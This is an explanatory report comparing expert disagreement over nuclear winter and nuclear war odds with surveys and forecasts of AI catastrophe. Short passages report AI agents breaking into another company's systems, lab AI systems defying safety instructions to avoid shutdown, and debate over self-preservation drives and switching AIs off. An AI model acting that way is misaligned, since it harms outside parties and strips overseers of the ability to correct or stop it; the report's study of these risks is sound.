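Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. The Los Alamos team replied that further simulations had not changed its conclusion. In 2020 a Lawrence Livermore group led by Benjamin Wagman varied the amount of fuel in its simulations. With little fuel per square metre, the smoke stayed low and rain removed it, but with a dense load, the smoke reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for years. Each side may therefore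 be right about a different kind of city.

Wildfires have confirmed the Rutgers group's assumption that soot can rise when sunlight heats it. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada entered the stratosphere, rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months and remained visible to satellites for more than eight months. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume*, Yu and colleagues (2019) attributed the rise to the sun's heating of the soot. But the fires put only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and very little of that was soot, so they are poor evidence of how much soot a burning city would send up.

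The most alarming estimates concern the last step, from cooling to hunger. Xia and colleagues (2022), who include Robock and Toon, estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These totals are subject to all the uncertainties about the fires and the soot. They also depend on assumptions about trade, food stocks and how much of the crops now fed to animals people could eat instead.

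The dispute weakens the claim that everybody agreed about nuclear danger. Afina and Lewis wrote that fewer than a hundred weapons would destroy the conditions for human habitation, but neither group's result for a hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons supports this. Vermeer counted nuclear winter among the well-described consequences that make nuclear risk clear, but experts dispute it more than any other consequence.

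### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies published their review of this research in June 2025. The committee began with access to classified work on soot, then reviewed the open literature. It ran no climate models of its own, and its assignment excluded fallout.

The committee proposed four wars for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today, and some had assumed that states would fire everything they had. The National Academies consider it more likely that a state would use about half of its arsenal. They found large gaps at nearly every later step as well:

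| Step | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Targets | Choices made during the war could greatly raise or lower the number of explosions |
| Fuel burned | Researchers know far less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests |
| Soot produced | Estimates of the soot from a given fire are highly uncertain |
| Height reached | Fire models often cannot handle intense urban fires, so the height of the smoke is hard to predict |
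| Time aloft | The amount of soot that rain would remove is a major unknown |
| Cooling | Scientists simulate the climate relatively well, though work on the oceans relies on a single model |
| Crops and ecosystems | Most research concerns gradual warming, and few models can represent sudden cooling |
| Society | Human behaviour makes the outcome very hard to predict |

The National Academies committee found that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain from a nuclear war to its effects on society. It said that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand fires, ecosystems and societies much less, so no one can put precise figures on the environmental and social consequences of a given war. The committee added that policy is most needed on the subjects where uncertainty is greatest.

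The committee accepted that a nuclear war would do severe environmental damage, and it did not dismiss nuclear winter as a myth. As Ross notes, it also found wide agreement in the literature that large amounts of soot in the upper air would cool the whole planet. It mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible, and recommended that US agencies organise comparison projects in which different teams run the same cases through their models. Climate scientists have long used this method to find out why their forecasts differ, but better comparisons would still need better data on what modern cities contain and how it burns.

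### Institutions and interests

Ross explains the dispute partly by who employs the scientists. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. The findings matter to strategy because the threat of a first strike is less credible if burning an enemy's cities would also starve the attacker, an outcome some civilian researchers call "self-assured destruction".

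*UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) describes a warning that Christopher Yeaw gave the National Academies committee in 2023. Yeaw works at a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, the military command for nuclear forces. He warned against giving Russia and China the impression that fear of environmental damage would stop the United States from using its weapons, because this would undermine deterrence. His warning is some direct evidence that strategists worry about what officials appear to believe, but it has no bearing on how high soot rises.

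Ross sympathises with the civilian scientists, though he accepts that criticism of their work is often reasonable. His explanation fits the history better than the recent results. Los Alamos published a simulation that matched the Rutgers cooling, and Livermore published one in which dense fuel cooled the Earth. A laboratory with an interest in dismissing nuclear winter would have had little reason to publish either. The civilian side also has political hopes. Robock told Diaz-Maurin that he expects a new United Nations study to bring more countries into the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Interests may influence a team's initial assumptions, but other teams can change those assumptions and run the model again.

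### How likely is a nuclear war?

No model of this kind exists for the probability of nuclear war. The best-known estimate concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, reported that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who had attended the same meetings, later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred.

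The two men were estimating slightly different things, since a war might have stayed non-nuclear. Even so, they had seen the same intelligence, and their figures differ by a factor of thirty or more. Neither knew at the time that the Soviet Union had already placed short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba for use against an invasion, which American officials learned only decades later. The crisis ended without war, but this does not show who was right, because an event with even odds still fails to happen half the time.

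For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters.

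Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' median works out to a chance of about 1 in 410 each year, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 2,090. No nuclear catastrophe of this size has happened in the 81 years since 1945. The chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 82 per cent if the experts' yearly rate had applied throughout, and about 96 per cent with the superforecasters' rate. Because the actual outcome was likely under either rate, it hardly helps anyone choose between them.

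With no events in 81 years, we can rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is about fifteen times the experts' figure. Waiting longer would not help much, because if the experts were right, it would take more than 1,200 years for the chance of at least one catastrophe to reach 95 per cent.

Experts can't measure the probability of war the way engineers measured weapons effects, by repeating an experiment hundreds of times while the laws of physics stayed the same. The probability of war does not stay fixed, because leaders, alliances, warning systems and the number of nuclear states have all changed since 1962. Nobody can rerun a crisis under the same conditions to see how often it ends in war.

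Close calls have been much more common than nuclear wars, but they are hard to use for estimating the risk. Anyone who counts them must judge how close each one came, and Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about that for a crisis they had managed together. Past accuracy also gives no firm reason to prefer the superforecasters' median to the experts', because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting rare events over two decades.

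### A new United Nations study

In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed an international study of what a nuclear war would do. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The United States had abstained in committee, and the official record shows no American vote in December.

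The resolution created a scientific panel to examine the effects of a nuclear war, including those on the climate, public health and the economy, over periods from days to decades. Unlike the National Academies' committee, the panel will cover fallout. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed 21 members. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, and the last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988.

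Its members include people from both sides of the climate dispute. Manvendra Dubey is a senior scientist at Los Alamos, and Stenchikov worked on the early Soviet model and co-wrote the 2007 climate study with Robock. Agreement between them about soot would therefore be more convincing than another paper from either side.

The panel first met in September 2025 and chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, as a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). This was an unhelpful way to begin an impartial review, because billions of people survive even in the famine estimates of Xia and colleagues.

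Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation on the panel's work with governments, scientists and campaigners, held in New York on 30 April 2026. The UN's disarmament office scheduled a further session in Geneva for September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, still described the assessment as under way.

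The British government opposed the panel, arguing in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that the world had long known the facts and that a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence". It also considered the panel's aims vague and objected to the cost. France explained its vote too, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) does not list Russia among the states that did so. According to the same disarmament group's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried, without success, to persuade other NATO members to vote against the panel.

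The British argument is sound on whether a nuclear war would be a disaster. A government does not need a soot estimate to know that hundreds of explosions over cities would kill millions of people. But if the question is how far the disaster would spread, the argument is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' findings. It is still unclear whether a nuclear war in South Asia would also starve people in Africa or Europe, and the answer matters a great deal to countries that have no nuclear weapons and no part in the war.

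Even a successful report would not settle how likely nuclear war is, because the panel's mandate covers only the consequences. Expert consensus is strong on the effects of a nuclear explosion but weak on the global consequences of a war. Scientists agree that enough soot would cool the Earth, but not on how much soot a given war would send into the atmosphere. There is no consensus on the probability of nuclear war.

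## How far apart are expert estimates of AI catastrophe?

Public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Lists of p(doom) figures usually include Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at less than 0.01 per cent. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he argues that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, because AI will shape what information everyone sees. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent or higher.

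Estimates from two people at opposite extremes show little about what the rest of the field thinks. Surveys are more informative, but they differ in how they define AI catastrophe. It can mean mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and an estimate for one of these doesn't apply to the others.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

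AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a version with a 100-year limit, and others saw one about humans being unable to control AI systems. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

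The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the incidents of 2026, including the one in July when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

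The previous survey, from October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) called it the largest of its kind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the 1,321 people who answered the same general question gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

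The median doubled in a little over a year, but this is weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5 or 10 per cent, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. The median can be 5 per cent when just under half of respondents say 10 per cent or more, but it rises to at least 10 once just over half do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The share in 2024 was 51 per cent, and even a random sample as large as that year's would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

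### Existential-risk specialists and forecasters

People who work full-time on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent.

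The summit's question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The figure is therefore an upper limit on these people's estimates of the risk from AI, although AI probably accounts for much of it. The organisers had also invited people who already thought such risks were worth devoting a career to.

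The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2024 survey of nuclear forecasts, also has a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives these medians:

| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
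|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their probabilities roughly doubled. Different assumptions about the speed of progress can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the experts and the superforecasters.

A much smaller poll of AI researchers gave results closer to those of AI Impacts. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent of the same people expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The two answers are compatible, since someone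 who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster may still think a good outcome more likely.

### The same tournament, two dangers

These figures alone don't show whether opinion is more divided on AI than on other dangers. The best source for that comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, made forecasts about several threats, including AI and nuclear weapons.

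The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Karger and colleagues published these medians for the period to 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023):

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
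| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe was nearly three times as large for AI as for nuclear weapons, but the gap between their extinction estimates was almost the same for both. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while specialists thought an AI catastrophe was more likely.

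The comparison is imperfect because the same superforecasters estimated both risks, while AI specialists gave the figures for AI and nuclear specialists gave those for nuclear weapons. Ratios can also make a disagreement about very small numbers look as serious as one about larger numbers. The gap on extinction was 2.6 percentage points for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear weapons.

Specialists and forecasters can disagree for decades about rare events that nobody can observe repeatedly, so the newness of AI does not by itself explain the gap between their estimates. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years by 2022, and although the two groups were fairly close on the risk of nuclear catastrophe, their estimates of the risk of extinction differed more than sevenfold. In the institute's 2024 nuclear study, which asked about a far smaller disaster, the experts' median estimate was five times the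 superforecasters'.

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI also looks smaller in the newest figures. Between the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12 to 5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose slightly, from 2.13 to 2.4 per cent. The ratio of the two medians fell from 5.6 to 2.1, about the same as the ratio for nuclear catastrophe in 2022.

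This narrowing may have come mostly from the institute recruiting different experts. About 42 per cent of the experts in the 2022 tournament, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. A panel with a different mix of experts could give a lower median even if nobody had changed their mind.

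In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about the risk of mass death from AI than from nuclear weapons, but their disagreement about the risk of extinction was no greater for AI.

Medians also don't show the disagreement within each group, which is much wider than any plausible difference between two groups' medians. Seven of the tournament's participants put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

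### What the questions ask

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but people often leave out disempowerment when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all". The survey does not support that claim, because a respondent could have answered 10 per cent while thinking that nearly all of that risk was disempowerment.

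AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it does not know how respondents divided their probability between extinction and other disasters. It has some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because a number of respondents described other outcomes in written comments. Disempowerment is also hard to define. One attendee at the 2026 summit would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

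Estimates are also hard to compare when their deadlines differ, are missing or are misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would bring the deadline forward by about six years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without stating a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

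These three figures aren't directly comparable. Williams's is conditional on a policy failure, so his unconditional estimate could be much lower. But Hubinger's figure does conflict with the forecasting panel's median. The panel's experts gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gave at least a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone within less than half that time.

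Estimates can depend even more on how catastrophe is defined than on the deadline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The panel's median for the same year was 0.3 per cent, about a seventieth of the Delphi figure. But the Delphi study counted any event with mass casualties or losses of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. Both estimates could be right, because a severe cyberattack could do that much damage without killing anyone.

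The form of the answer may have the largest effect. Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of low probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reports that the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual wording. A reduction of that size would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million.

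AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was tiny would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not to 5. It adds that researchers have found the effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of people who have not. The rounding argument works only if respondents have a figure in mind before they see the question. If many of them make one up on the spot, the examples and the answer format could easily determine what they write. The experiment needs to be repeated with AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities than most people.

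### Averages of very different answers

The mean answer is far above the median in every round of the AI Impacts survey for which both figures are available. A few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. Suppose ten people put the risk at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 10 per cent and the mean is 18.3, as in the 2024 survey. If the person who answered 80 had answered 20 instead, the mean would drop to 12.3 and the median would still be 10.

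The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical researcher thinks, because a few extreme answers can't move it far. But it doesn't show how many respondents are very worried. A quarter of them gave at least 25 per cent, which might reasonably matter to a government deciding how much to spend on safety. Neither average measures the danger itself. If half the respondents gave answers near zero and many of the rest gave answers above 25 per cent, a large share of them must be badly wrong, whatever the true risk is.

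Ten per cent may also be turning into a stock answer. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, said that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Used this way, 10 per cent seems to mean roughly "unlikely, but far too likely to accept". Agreement among people who choose the number for that reason does not corroborate their estimates.

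Language models give the same answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The median was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models were probably trained on text that included the published surveys, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

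### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

Soon after the 2023 survey's results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers to the survey's questions, funding and choice of respondents, and to the idea of running such a survey at all. AI Impacts later answered most of these objections in its FAQ.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. The objection about assumptions does not apply to the question behind the headline figure, which mentions only future advances in AI. As for the objection about viewpoint, AI Impacts says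 that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This reduces the problem only for that half.

A survey that names a danger will find more concern about it than one that lets people answer in their own words. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, because a person can see a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about something else. But it shows that the median doesn't measure how much researchers think about extinction.

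Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. AI Impacts answers that it could easily find funding without pleasing anyone, and that it spent much of the money paying respondents about $50 each to raise the response rate. Funding is a fair reason to examine a survey closely, and critics can check this one for biased questions because AI Impacts has published them.

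The objection about who replies is more serious. People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions on it, which can greatly skew the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the 2023 question, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend, although differences in wording and date may also have contributed to the gap.

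The same weakness affects the interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are over-represented. Irving's and Nanda's estimates both come from this series.

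AI Impacts took more care, writing to every researcher it could reach and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people who started quit over the risk questions. It did find some bias in who replied. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and gave higher estimates of the risk.

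The views of the nine in ten researchers who did not respond in 2024 remain unknown. If those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share holding that view would be about 26 per cent rather than 51, and the true median would be below 10 per cent. A threefold difference seems large for an invitation that does not mention risk, but even then about a quarter of the field would see at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

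AI Impacts' strongest evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. This group is unlikely to include campaigners, yet its median estimate in 2023 was 5 per cent, the same as for everyone else. This largely rebuts the claim that worried activists produced the result.

Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as the whole sample, that supports Dietterich's doubt, because it suggests the median reflects little study. Expertise in building AI systems may not help much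 either, because the risk also depends on how governments, companies and armed forces behave.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it. The forecasting panel's questions about 2030 are easier to score, but if no catastrophe happens by then, estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent will look about equally good.

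AI Impacts concedes much of this. It calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says people should treat the figures as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study. Its main defence is that the survey refutes a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This holds even under the worst assumptions about who replied, because about 760 published AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more.

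## Why do AI experts disagree, and what would bring them closer?

Many AI experts disagree about catastrophe because they disagree about what an advanced AI system would be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who took part, about 10 per cent, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. They also said how well they knew certain ideas from machine learning and AI safety research.

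### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think people could always switch off a misbehaving system and talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

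| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
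| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differed from the other respondents much more about whether people could switch off an AI than about whether AIs will develop drives. They made up only 9 per cent of respondents, fewer than a dozen people, so their averages are rough. But the pattern suggests that experts disagree mainly about whether people could stop a system that resisted them, and less about whether such a system will ever exist.

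The two views also divide experts less sharply than their names suggest, since many respondents answered somewhere in the middle. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.07 for the statement about tools and 1.19 for the one about overstated risks. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed.

Field reports that 77 or 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 per cent called those risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Respondents could therefore agree that researchers should be concerned while disagreeing about how serious the risks are.

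### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. People who knew the idea better tended to be less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

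The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The few safety researchers in the sample might also account for most of the correlation. Suppose they score two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and familiarity scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 (both numbers are invented). Given the real gap between the groups' answers on whether the risks are overstated, this would give a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

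The survey included an experiment that could have supported Field's explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

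### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much more intensive approach. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

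The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated in an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which one person from each side had to summarise the other's views.

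Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below one trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

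Arguments account for even less of the change in estimates than the table suggests. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they don't know the case for concern. The sceptics had studied it for two working weeks, questioned specialists about it and hardly changed their views. Most of them were forecasters, though, so machine-learning researchers might react differently. And because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided the field is as a whole.

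### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned 37 into forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. A consistent forecaster's estimates have to satisfy this equation:

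risk now = (chance of event × risk if it happens) + (chance it doesn't happen × risk if it doesn't)

In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, so they would agree almost completely.

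The real participants were nothing like Alice and Bob. These were some of the more informative questions, with each group's medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
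| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether the evaluators would make this finding. If they did, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold but remain 24 percentage points below the concerned group's. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5 per cent.

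The equation explains part of this, because people who give a small estimate of the risk must think they are unlikely to raise it by much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, since a one in ten chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent.

For both groups, one of the most informative events was people they trusted changing their minds. Each side apparently treats its own experts' opinions as a summary of evidence that it can't assess alone. This is reasonable, but it makes agreement harder to start because each group is partly waiting for its own members to change their views.

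Most of the questions run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group's short-term forecasts were better. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI systems in laboratory settings have already broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is relevant to one of the three abilities in the evaluators' question, but it doesn't show that a system could copy itself and survive outside the laboratory.

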